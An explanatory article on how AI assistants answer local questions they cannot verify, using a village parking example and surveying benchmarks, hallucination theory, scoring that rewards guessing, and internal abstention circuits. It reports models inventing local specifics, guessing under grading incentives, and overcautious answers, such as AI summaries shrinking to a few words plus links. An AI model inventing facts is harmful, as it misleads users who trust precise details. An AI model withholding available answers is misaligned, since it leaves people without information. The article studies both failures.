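# How AI Assistants Should Answer Local Questions They Cannot Verify

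## What makes a local question hard to check

The answer to a hyperlocal question depends on a single neighbourhood, town, street or site, and may be wrong a few miles away. Suppose a visitor to a town of 4,000 people asks an AI assistant whether they can leave a car overnight on Mill Street during the winter festival. The answer depends on a rule (what the parking ordinance allows), a current condition (whether the town has closed the street that night) and some know-how (where residents park when it is closed), and different people know each of these.

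*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Among users, 86% search for information with chatbots, or 42% of all adults. An even larger share of adults, 60%, read the AI summaries above search results. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% give distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. Pew's list of uses doesn't include local questions, so the share of adults who ask them is unknown. The share for any one subject can be small. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults ask chatbots about the election.

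### The rule, the closure and the know-how

The town with Mill Street closely resembles Saranac Lake, a real village of about 4,900 people in northern New York that holds a ten-day winter carnival.

The village board makes the parking rule, the clerk keeps the text, and the police enforce it. Because the text is on file and changes only when the board votes, an outsider can normally confirm it from anywhere. Under the Village of Saranac Lake's *Winter Parking Ban*, drivers must keep all vehicles off village streets between 2 and 6 a.m. from November 15 to April 15, and the village may ticket a car or tow it at the owner's expense. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Overnight street parking bans are in effect* (2018) listed the same hours and dates, which suggests that such rules change slowly. Going by the rule alone, a carnival visitor may not park on the street during those hours.

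Some ordinances leave part of the decision to an official. Under *No Overnight Parking During Winter Months 2:00am-6:00am*, from the Village of Allouez, Wisconsin, the ban runs to March 31, but the village administrator may lift it after March 15 if the weather permits. A reader therefore cannot tell from the ordinance alone whether the ban applies on March 20.

The public works department, the police and festival organisers decide whether a street is open tonight. Any notice they post goes out of date within days or hours, and an outsider can confirm the closure only by finding the notice in time or by phoning. In February 2025, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *SL parking ban this weekend* (2025), Saranac Lake banned parking on all village streets from 4 p.m. on Saturday to 6 a.m. on Monday, ahead of 6 to 10 inches of snow. A driver who knew only the standing rule would have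 thought it safe to park at 8 p.m. that Saturday, and the car could have been towed. The village kept several municipal lots open that weekend, then closed one of them, on Dorsey Street, overnight the following Wednesday.

Notices like these can also be too brief to be clear. The Village of Saranac Lake's *Snow Removal* page lists lots that close on Wednesday, February 4 and the next day, but doesn't give the year. Readers have to work out that the weekdays fit 2026, when the carnival opened on February 6. The *Winter Carnival* listing for the closing fireworks on February 15, 2026 gives a time for road closures, 6:15 p.m., but not the names of the roads.

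Residents, shopkeepers and plough crews mostly know from memory where else to park. This knowledge changes slowly, few people write it down, and an outsider can seldom confirm it without asking someone who lives there. The Village of Saranac Lake (2024) explained some of it in a February 2024 newsletter, which said that a flashing light at the Dorsey Street lot means no overnight parking there and that drivers can use the Pontiac and Sears lots. A visitor who had missed the newsletter would have to guess what the light meant. In neighbouring Tupper Lake, the Adirondack Daily Enterprise reported, a village trustee asked people to park on side streets on mornings after a snowstorm so that crews could clear the main roads. Because this was a request, a search of the ordinance would not turn it up.

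People rely heavily on this kind of knowledge to recognise a local. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025) had 230 people chat with human and language-model partners and judge whether each was local. Participants judged humans more accurately than models, particularly when the conversation included details such as street nicknames. They usually took the models for outsiders, citing vague descriptions of places and a lack of personal memories.

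The visitor needs all of this information together. Answering "no" based on the ordinance alone would be correct, but the visitor would still have nowhere to park. A resident's tip about the lot behind Dorsey Street doesn't help on the night crews clear that lot.

### Where checking breaks down

Verification can fail in four ways, and the remedy differs for each.

Some local facts are not published online. In the winter of 2019–20, under the *Winter Parking and Sidewalk Regulations* of Cold Spring, New York, drivers could phone a recorded message after 5 p.m. to learn whether the village would enforce its overnight ban that evening. The regulation was online, but each night's decision was available only by phone. Other facts are online but hard to find. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a test of what models know about 526 US counties, notes that answers often sit in county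 newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports, which search engines rarely index in full. Someone may have to piece the answer together from several of these sources.

A local fact may also have changed since it was published. A tourism page, *Saranac Lake Winter Carnival*, gives the 2026 dates as January 30 to February 8, but the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Winter Carnival parade entries now accepted* (2025) gives February 6 to 15, so a visitor who trusted the page could have arrived a week early. The organisers may have moved the dates, or the page may have been wrong from the start. The page also puts the parade on "Saturday, February 8", which was a Sunday in 2026 but a Saturday in 2025, so at least that line looks left over from the year before.

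It is harder to tell when the online text of an ordinance is out of date. The City of Oakbrook Terrace's *Municipal Code Book* page warns that recent amendments are already law but do not appear on the website until the yearly update. American Legal Publishing's *Ordinances Pending Review for Codification*, a notice from a company that puts municipal codes online, lists ordinances that councils have passed but the publisher has not yet reviewed. Both advise readers to ask the clerk.

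A search can also find the right kind of rule for the wrong place. The United States has 288 communities called Fairview and 256 called Midway, according to an undated count in the U.S. Geological Survey's *What is the most frequent community name in the United States?*, and there is a Riverside in 46 states. Similar names cause the same problem. The town of Saranac, with about 3,900 people, is less than thirty miles from the village of Saranac Lake, which spreads over three towns and two counties. Rules can differ between places this close together. The Town of Ausable's *Seasonal Parking Ban in Effect* gives that New York town's hours as 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., so a car on the street at 11 p.m. in January breaks the law there but is within the ordinary rule in Saranac Lake. Lake Placid's ban, as of 2018, ran to April 30, two weeks longer than Saranac Lake's. Any of these rules sounds plausible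 for any of these places, so a visitor who receives the wrong one has no reason to doubt it.

The remaining failure is that the question leaves out a detail needed to answer it. Many towns have a Mill Street, so no source can settle a visitor's question about one if the visitor doesn't name the town. The answer to "Is tomorrow bin day?" may depend on which side of the road the user lives on. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a US organisation that works on elections, included a question about a voter's closest polling place but gave only the state. The study notes that an AI platform cannot know the voter's address and match it to a precinct map. This is the easiest of the four failures to fix, because the assistant can often ask for the missing detail.

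### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model learns from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. After training, the model has no copy of the text to consult. Its stored knowledge of a place, which research papers call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from its parameters alone. Researchers measure this knowledge by testing the model closed-book, meaning without search, maps or other tools.

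Most assistants can add a second step. The model writes a search query or a request to a tool such as a map database, software runs it, and the model uses the returned text along with the user's question to write its answer. Basing an answer on retrieved text is called grounding. The model may skip this step because the product does not offer it or because nothing in the question triggered it.

A model's stored knowledge stops at the date when its training text ends, so it cannot include this weekend's closure of Mill Street. That text may also contain little about a town of 4,000 people. Grounding can retrieve a newer notice but not a fact that nobody published, and a loose query is as likely to return a neighbouring town's ordinance as the right one. How often models get local facts wrong should be measured with tests as fine-grained as *LimoBench* (2026), which has 82 queries about West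 Lafayette, Indiana.

An answer's wording gives little sign of where it came from. "Overnight parking on Mill Street is free after 6 p.m." reads the same whether the model drew it from a current ordinance, a page about another Mill Street, or the general pattern of sentences about parking. A false statement that the assistant presents as fact is a hallucination. A fabricated specific is a hallucination that invents a name, number, date, rule or contact, such as a section of the town code that does not exist or a phone number for a parking office the town never had. Such details are especially harmful because people tend to take precision as a sign that somebody checked.

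A well-behaved assistant would say how confident it is, and its stated confidence would match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. Of all the claims an assistant makes at 70% confidence, about 70% should be true. Because calibration is measured over many answers, an assistant can have excellent calibration and still give one visitor a wrong answer about parking that gets their car towed.

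Abstention is declining to answer because the assistant's confidence is too low to support an answer. Referral is naming a source, office or group of people that can settle the matter. Deferral is leaving a question, or part of one, to a better-placed source, and it usually combines abstention on that part with a referral. The option to defer on only part of a question is very important for local questions. An assistant might state the winter parking ban from the village's own page and defer only on the festival closure, giving the number of the public works department. An assistant that says "I can't help with local parking" abstains on everything, including the part that anyone could have looked up.

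### Inventing an answer and withholding one

An assistant can fail a visitor by confidently inventing an answer. In early 2026, tourists went looking for hot springs at Weldborough, in a remote part of Tasmania, because an AI-generated article on a tour operator's website had listed them among the island's seven best for the year. Weldborough has never had hot springs (Euronews, 2026). Although the claim appeared in a blog article rather than a chat, an assistant makes the same kind of error when it fills a gap in its knowledge of a small place. Until the company deleted the article, an assistant searching the web for hot springs in Tasmania could also have found it and repeated the claim with a citation.

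The opposite failure is to refuse, or to give only a blanket warning, when a useful answer was available. States United recorded something close to this while testing Google's AI summaries on election questions. On or around February 2, 2026, many of the summaries shrank from an average of 224.5 words to nine, followed by a list of links. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards none did, and voters had to choose among an average of 9.6 links. The longer answers were often incomplete, but the researchers found no verifiable factual errors in them in that round of testing, so the change took information away from voters without removing any known errors.

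That result covers a fixed set of questions in three states, on a subject where public offices have a legal duty to publish and maintain the facts. Nobody has that duty for the lot behind the bakery, so an assistant that wrote as freely about Mill Street as about voter registration would probably invent more. Adding a standard warning such as "Local rules may vary" to every reply does not help the visitor tell correct answers from false ones, because it applies equally to both.

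Reducing one of these errors can also increase the other. An assistant can avoid inventing parking rules by never answering, or avoid withholding good answers by always answering, so a score for either error alone rewards bad behaviour. The consequences also differ. The visitor's car may be towed after a false yes, whereas a needless refusal means a phone call if the village office is open. At nine on a Saturday night, the visitor may simply park and hope. Refusing to answer is mostly unhelpful when the question is about the ordinance, because the village publishes it. But a firm yes or no about tonight's closure is a guess when no current notice has turned up.

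## What models know about small places without looking anything up

An assistant that answers the Mill Street question from stored knowledge cannot know about tonight's closure, but it might know the parking rule or where people park. Closed-book tests give some idea of how likely it is to know such things, although none of the main ones covers a town of 4,000 people. The closest ones cover the streets of one university city in Indiana, several hundred US counties, and the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

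### Streets and shops in West Lafayette

*LimoBench*, from November 2026, is the newest and most local of these tests. It covers part of West Lafayette, home to Purdue University. The city is much bigger than the Mill Street town but is not a large city. Researchers, most of them at Purdue, took a fixed copy of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and selected an area of 35.7 square kilometres containing 494 places of interest. They then wrote 82 questions whose answers mapping software could compute. Seventy of the questions name their places outright, ten for each of seven map operations.

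| Operation | Example | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | Give the coordinates of a named gym | A point within 50 metres |
| Reverse geocoding | Name what stands at a dropped pin | The right place or address |
| Direction | Which way is one building from another? | The exact one of eight compass points |
| Routing | How far is it by bike between two places? | A distance within 1% |
| Range search | Which pharmacies lie inside a given rectangle? | Partial credit for a partly right list |
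| Nearest neighbours | What are the five supermarkets closest to a school? | Partial credit |
| Spatial join | Which car repair shops and pubs are within 200 metres of each other? | Partial credit |

Partial credit follows the F1 score, 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of listed places that are correct and r is the share of correct places that the model listed. If a model names five supermarkets and two of them are among the five nearest, p and r are both 0.4, so the model scores 0.4.

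The closed-book scores come from the 70 plainly worded questions, each asked three times. The other 12 questions use nicknames and descriptions, and the researchers gave them only to models with map tools.

GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, scored 3.1%, and even that may overstate what it had stored. It got about two of the ten direction questions right, which is nearly all of its score, since two right answers out of 70 make 2.9%. Picking compass points at random would get one or two of the ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 9.4% overall and got four of the ten directions right. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%, just ahead of OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Sol at 11.5%. No model scored above 13.3% on geocoding or routing, and scores for naming what stands at a pin or listing nearby places were close to zero.

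More thinking time hardly helped. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the average wait grew from 6 seconds to 28 and the cost roughly quadrupled. We would expect this if the model lacked the facts, because reasoning can combine facts a model has stored but can't supply missing ones, such as which corner a pharmacy is on. Luna did understand the questions, since it scored 99.3% once it had map tools.

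The strict scoring matters more for some questions than for others. Few lifelong residents could give the coordinates of their gym to within 50 metres, and a visitor looking for a car park would be happy with "behind the library". A low geocoding score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could give useful directions. The supermarket question is fairer because plenty of residents could answer it from memory, and the models did even worse on it.

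Before the main test, the researchers ran a small probe in four cities to see whether West Lafayette was unusual. They gave Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten geocoding and ten reverse-geocoding questions per city and measured the errors. Average errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, and were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. An error of a few hundred metres puts the visitor's car in the wrong lot, and one of several kilometres puts it outside the village. The probe is weak evidence for a gap between small and large places, though, because it used few questions and a single run, and Indianapolis is itself a large city. The result fits better with *LimoBench*'s explanation that models learn a place less precisely when less of their training text describes it.

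### When the answer belongs to a bigger town nearby

When a model answers a question about a small place incorrectly, its answer is often correct for a better-known place. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models, mostly from 2025, the coordinates of cities around the world and asked for each city's name. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers had the right country, 26–73% the right province or state, and 1–23% the right city. When a model got the city wrong, it still got the country right four times in five.

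The substitutions followed a pattern. GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a nearby state capital, when given a point in Emure-Ekiti, Nigeria. When given Villanueva in Colombia, it answered Maicao, which is in the same province but 50 kilometres away. It also confused places when given names instead of coordinates. In another task, the list of places included Rye, a town in Australia, but GPT-4.1 mistook it for Rye in England and answered incorrectly.

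The scoring is also somewhat harsh, because the database represents each city as a single point and a model that names the adjoining city gets no credit. But the models do seem to have had only rough knowledge. When Truong and colleagues randomly shifted the coordinates by up to about a kilometre, accuracy barely changed. In a separate check, they gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. The answers were within a tenth of a degree only 8.3% of the time on average.

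Every city in that test has more than 15,000 people, so the town with Mill Street would be too small to appear. The questions also weren't about parking. But if the same pattern holds for rules, a model with nothing stored about a village would tend to give the ordinance of the nearest town that people write about. For example, it could give a visitor to Saranac Lake the dates from Lake Placid's ordinance.

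### Facts about counties

LocalBench, the test of 526 counties that Gao and colleagues published in November 2025, has far more questions than *LimoBench* and covers more of what residents talk about. Of its 14,782 questions, 6,120 come from the census and similar official sources, based on 34 statistics for each of 180 counties, split equally among urban, suburban and rural. Half of these questions ask for a figure and half ask how two counties compare. Another 4,000 come from Reddit discussion boards for towns and cities, and 4,662 from local news of 2020 and 2021. One sample question asks which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was at the contract stage in March 2024.

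OpenAI's o3 model wrote the questions from the Reddit threads and news articles, and a second model filtered out questions that were vague, subjective or not tied to the county. For written answers, a third model judged whether the reply matched the reference answer, and it agreed with human judges in 96% of 200 cases. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 2% of the official figure.

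The table gives closed-book results for eight of the eleven models that Gao and colleagues tested without search, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Non-numerical questions, correct | Numerical questions, correct | Numerical questions, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% | 100% |
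| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.0% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5% | 4.0% | 100% |

The best model got just over half of the non-numerical questions right. Scores on these questions are probably slightly inflated, because they appear to include the county comparisons, and guessing would get about half of those right. Every model answered more than 99% of the non-numerical questions, so even the weaker ones almost never responded with "I don't know."

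Five models answered every numerical question, even though the prompts allowed them to express uncertainty, and between 87% and 98% of their answers were wrong. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, answered only 39.8% of the questions.

Gao and colleagues don't state whether GPT-4o's 6.2% accuracy is a share of all the questions or only of those it answered, so it is unclear whether its caution was useful. If it is a share of all the questions, GPT-4o got as many figures right as GPT-4.1 while giving wrong ones for about 34% of the questions, against 94%. Its selective accuracy, the share correct among the questions it answered, would then be about 16%, higher than that of any other closed-book model in the table. If the 6.2% covers only the questions it answered, GPT-4o's answers were wrong as often as GPT-4.1's, and it would have declined questions regardless of whether it could answer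 them correctly. Users would still have received fewer false figures, but only because GPT-4o answered fewer questions.

The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Gao and colleagues asked each model how sure it was and measured how closely its confidence tracked correctness on the non-numerical questions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the closed-book models, scored −0.09, so its confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right.

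Larger models did not do clearly better. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% on the non-numerical questions, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 27.5%. This is some reason to doubt that increasing scale alone will improve models' knowledge of small places, although *GPSBench* found that larger models did better within the same family.

However, the numerical half of LocalBench is very different from what people ask an assistant. It covers figures that hardly any resident could supply, such as the percentage of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised in 2022 and the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents in 2018. The 2% tolerance also means that if a county's median household income is $62,000, an answer of $60,000 counts as wrong, although it would serve most purposes. A model that is usually close can therefore get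 the same score as one that makes figures up.

The benchmark also gives no credit for declining to answer. If unanswered questions count as wrong, a model loses nothing by guessing and will sometimes be right by luck. The results are therefore good evidence that models of that period would guess precise local figures, but weaker evidence of how much they knew.

A county is also a large unit for a question about one street. The researchers sampled the census counties evenly, but the published scores pool urban and rural counties, so they don't show whether the models did worse in rural ones. The questions cover unwritten know-how only where somebody had posted about it on Reddit. In *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) propose to fill that gap by collecting residents' stories and putting them in a form AI systems can use.

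### National, state and town law

In the Mill Street question, a model seems most likely to have stored the parking ordinance, since it is a public document that rarely changes. The most useful evidence on this comes from models that are now out of date. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. They took 100 legal problems that people had posted on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed anything that revealed the location, then asked every model about every problem three times, as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Laws differ too much between places to compare directly, but the same problems, such as a landlord keeping a tenant's deposit, can arise anywhere.

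Each model had to answer the question, cite a law down to the section, and summarise that section. Two lawyers looked up the citations and compared the summaries with the text. They found hallucinations in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The city made more difference than the model, since the three models' overall rates ranged from 52% to 56%.

Some of these errors were harmless. For Los Angeles, one response correctly stated that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the subsection next to the right one, which the lawyers marked as a minor hallucination. A major error came in response to a question about what happens in Sydney when a defendant absconds. The model cited a real section of a real act and summarised it as a power to issue an arrest warrant, but the section is about offenders who ask the Supreme Court to review a revoked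 parole order. Counting only major errors, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%, a wider gap between Los Angeles and Sydney than when minor errors were included.

Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that does not exist. The errors were usually in the section cited or its contents, while the act itself was real. Such errors are harder for a user to catch because a quick search confirms that the act exists.

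In Australia, models made errors more often when citing a state law than a federal one, which is the finding most relevant to a village ordinance. They cited the federal Fair Work Act, which covers workers nationwide, 33 times, and 39% of those responses contained a hallucination. They cited the New South Wales tenancy act, which applies only in that state, 32 times and got it wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn a law better when more people write about it, and that they probably do worse on the laws of smaller jurisdictions.

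Part of that contrast comes from the subject matter. Housing questions produced more errors than employment questions in all three cities, by 12 percentage points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney, where employment law is mostly federal and tenancy law is state law. Family and criminal law questions had about the same error rates as each other within Los Angeles and within London. In Sydney, the rate was 56% for family questions, which mostly fall under federal law, and 68% for crime and traffic questions, which mostly fall under state law. So the level of government does seem to matter, at least for these models, although the tenancy result rests on a single act and 32 citations.

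Los Angeles may also have had an advantage unrelated to its size, because California gathers most of its law into a few large codes. That gives a model fewer chances to pick the wrong document. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London.

Models' stored knowledge of town rules is probably patchier still, and *Place Matters* offers little evidence about it. Curran and colleagues named cities so that council rules could be relevant, but the laws the models cited most were all state or national. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a large collection of US local ordinances, notes that these were formally public before, but nobody could study them by computer as a national body of text. The collection's county-by-county version keeps only one code per county, either the county's own or that of the largest municipality, so a village that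 is not the largest place in its county would be missing.

A model could still have learned the ordinance from the village's website or a newspaper. Its training data will also include many winter parking bans from other places, which help it describe how such bans usually work but also make the wrong hours easier to believe.

### Whether newer models do better in less-documented places

Legal tests of late-2024 models can't establish how current models behave. In the largest recent study, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 made-up users, who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby, and compared the suggested names with a database of real venues within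 five kilometres.

On average, 31.1% of the names the models gave matched no real restaurant in the area. Newer models had lower rates, with 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini, and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the unmatched restaurants may have opened after the researchers obtained the database in 2024, but the same neighbourhoods still had poor results when the researchers added listings from 2026.

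Models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visits, fewer Yelp reviews and lower population density. The number of visits had the strongest association and density had a weak one. With the other factors held equal, models also invented more restaurants in richer neighbourhoods, possibly because residents know the restaurants there well but little is written about them online. The results suggest that how often models invent restaurants depends on how much people have written about a place, which is related to its size but distinct from it.

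On average, the models also failed to mention 94.2% of the real venues within the search radius to any of the 320 users. Some omissions are unavoidable, because ten names cannot cover a dense city, but they were more common where there were few visits and reviews. The equivalent for parking would be naming the lot on the tourist map but never the one residents use.

Newer work confirms that models know less about some places than others, and that this gap has outlasted at least one generation of models. *LimoBench* cites an earlier benchmark, *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), for the same pattern across world regions. The evidence is fairly strong for a gap between well-documented and poorly documented places, but weaker for one between large and small places. Chen and colleagues studied only big cities and note that smaller ones remain untested,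 and the four-city probe was tiny.

A town of 4,000 is unlikely to be an exception. A few small places are widely covered online, and a model may well give the right dates for a village's famous festival even if its training data never included the village's parking rules. For most small places, an assistant can reasonably use stored knowledge to say that many snowy towns ban overnight street parking in winter and to work out what to search for, but it has no good basis for stating the hours of the ban on Mill Street.

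## Why a model invents a local detail, and how guessing can be detected

When a visitor asks about parking on Mill Street, a model without a search tool may answer that section 215-14 of the village code bans parking from 2 to 6 a.m., even if it never learned the village's rule. In training, a model learns the usual form of a parking ordinance very well but almost nothing about what any one village's ordinance says.

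### Rare facts in a familiar form

The main evidence on rare facts is old but unusually direct. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) mostly used models whose training text was public, so they could count the documents relevant to each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

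Questions about rare facts might just be harder. To test this, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model had also done badly on them. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents affects what a model learns.

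They also found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict whether the model would answer correctly. By the same logic, hundreds of articles about a village's winter carnival would do little to teach a model the village's parking hours.

A model may fail to recall a detail even if it trained on a document that contains it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant document in the model's own training data and gives it to the model to read again. This greatly improved accuracy on rarely covered questions. A model that trained on the village's parking page could therefore fail to recall the hours, yet answer correctly when given the page again.

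A model learns the form of an answer much more easily than the local fact itself. The town codes in its training text show how clerks number sections, and the winter parking bans show that such rules usually cover the early morning. The model can combine these patterns into a plausible ordinance for any town, including a town that does not exist.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to some false statements even if the text contains no errors.

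They first show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a true-or-false classifier: if it gives a statement a probability above some cut-off, count that as "true". Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ.

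V/E is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, so it is small when there are many wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, and ordinary training on text tends to make it small. For a birthday the model has never seen, no pattern separates the true date from the other 364, so the classifier can only guess. The model must therefore make errors when it writes birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the model has effectively not seen by using a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of the 100 birds seen on a walk belong to species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about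 20% of birthdays wrong. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once, and a village board's vote on parking would often appear in such notes.

The proof doesn't give an error rate for parking questions, because it assumes that answers are arbitrary and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Parking hours are only partly arbitrary, so a model that guesses "2 to 6 a.m." will be right more often than one that guesses a birthday. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. On the other hand, the proof leaves out the errors and outdated rules in real training text.

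The result also applies only to models that have not had further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could in principle train models to abstain too, so something else must explain why models still guess.

### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

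The effect appears in Kalai and colleagues' tests of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

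p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) = p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With this penalty, GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results would average −0.46 points per question and o4-mini's −2.10, which reverses their ranking.

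The same formula can convert an estimate of harm into a confidence threshold. Suppose a correct answer saves the visitor a phone call, and having the car towed is nine times as bad as making the call. The penalty is then 9 and the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), so the assistant should say "yes, you can park there" only if it is more than 90% sure. A wrong "no" does much less harm, so the assistant can say "no" with less confidence.

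Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not make it good at judging when it is right. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score the answers. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. Users also rarely state a penalty, so an assistant has to work out how much a wrong answer about parking would matter.

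### What happens inside a model before it answers

A model may guess even when its internal activity indicates that it should not. Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible first word. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the commit-abstain margin as the highest score among words that do not begin an abstention minus the highest score among words that do, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model favours answering.

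They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets that included unanswerable questions, such as ones whose supporting document the dataset's creators had removed. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was also positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models favoured answering those.

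Nguyen and colleagues looked for where the decision to answer or abstain arises in a model. They attached an adjustable gate to each component in the model's layers and tuned the gates to find which components the margin depended on. A median of 5.2% of components mattered, and these make up the circuit in the paper's title. The components that push the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

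The researchers then changed the strength of these components. Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the wrongful answers. Unexpectedly, when the researchers switched off the components that favour answering, the models answered more often and became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. These components therefore seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing the model to answer.

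Measuring the circuit's activity worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of these components to decide whether the model should answer. The classifier decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. It adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers lack for closed models.

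The study covers only unanswerable questions, which is its main limit when applied to local questions. It is relevant when a visitor doesn't name the town, or when a festival page gives the time of the road closures but not the roads. It doesn't test whether a model can detect that its hours for a real parking ban are wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case, because every question had a correct answer. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The less confident a model was in its first answer, the more likely it was to abstain when it could. Gemma abstained less when the researchers changed its internal activity to raise its confidence, and more when they lowered it. Models therefore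 use a form of confidence to decide whether to answer, though not all to the same degree. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

### Asking more than once

Developers can also look for guessing without access to a model's internals, most simply by asking the same question several times. A model that has stored a fact should keep giving it, while one that is guessing may give different answers.

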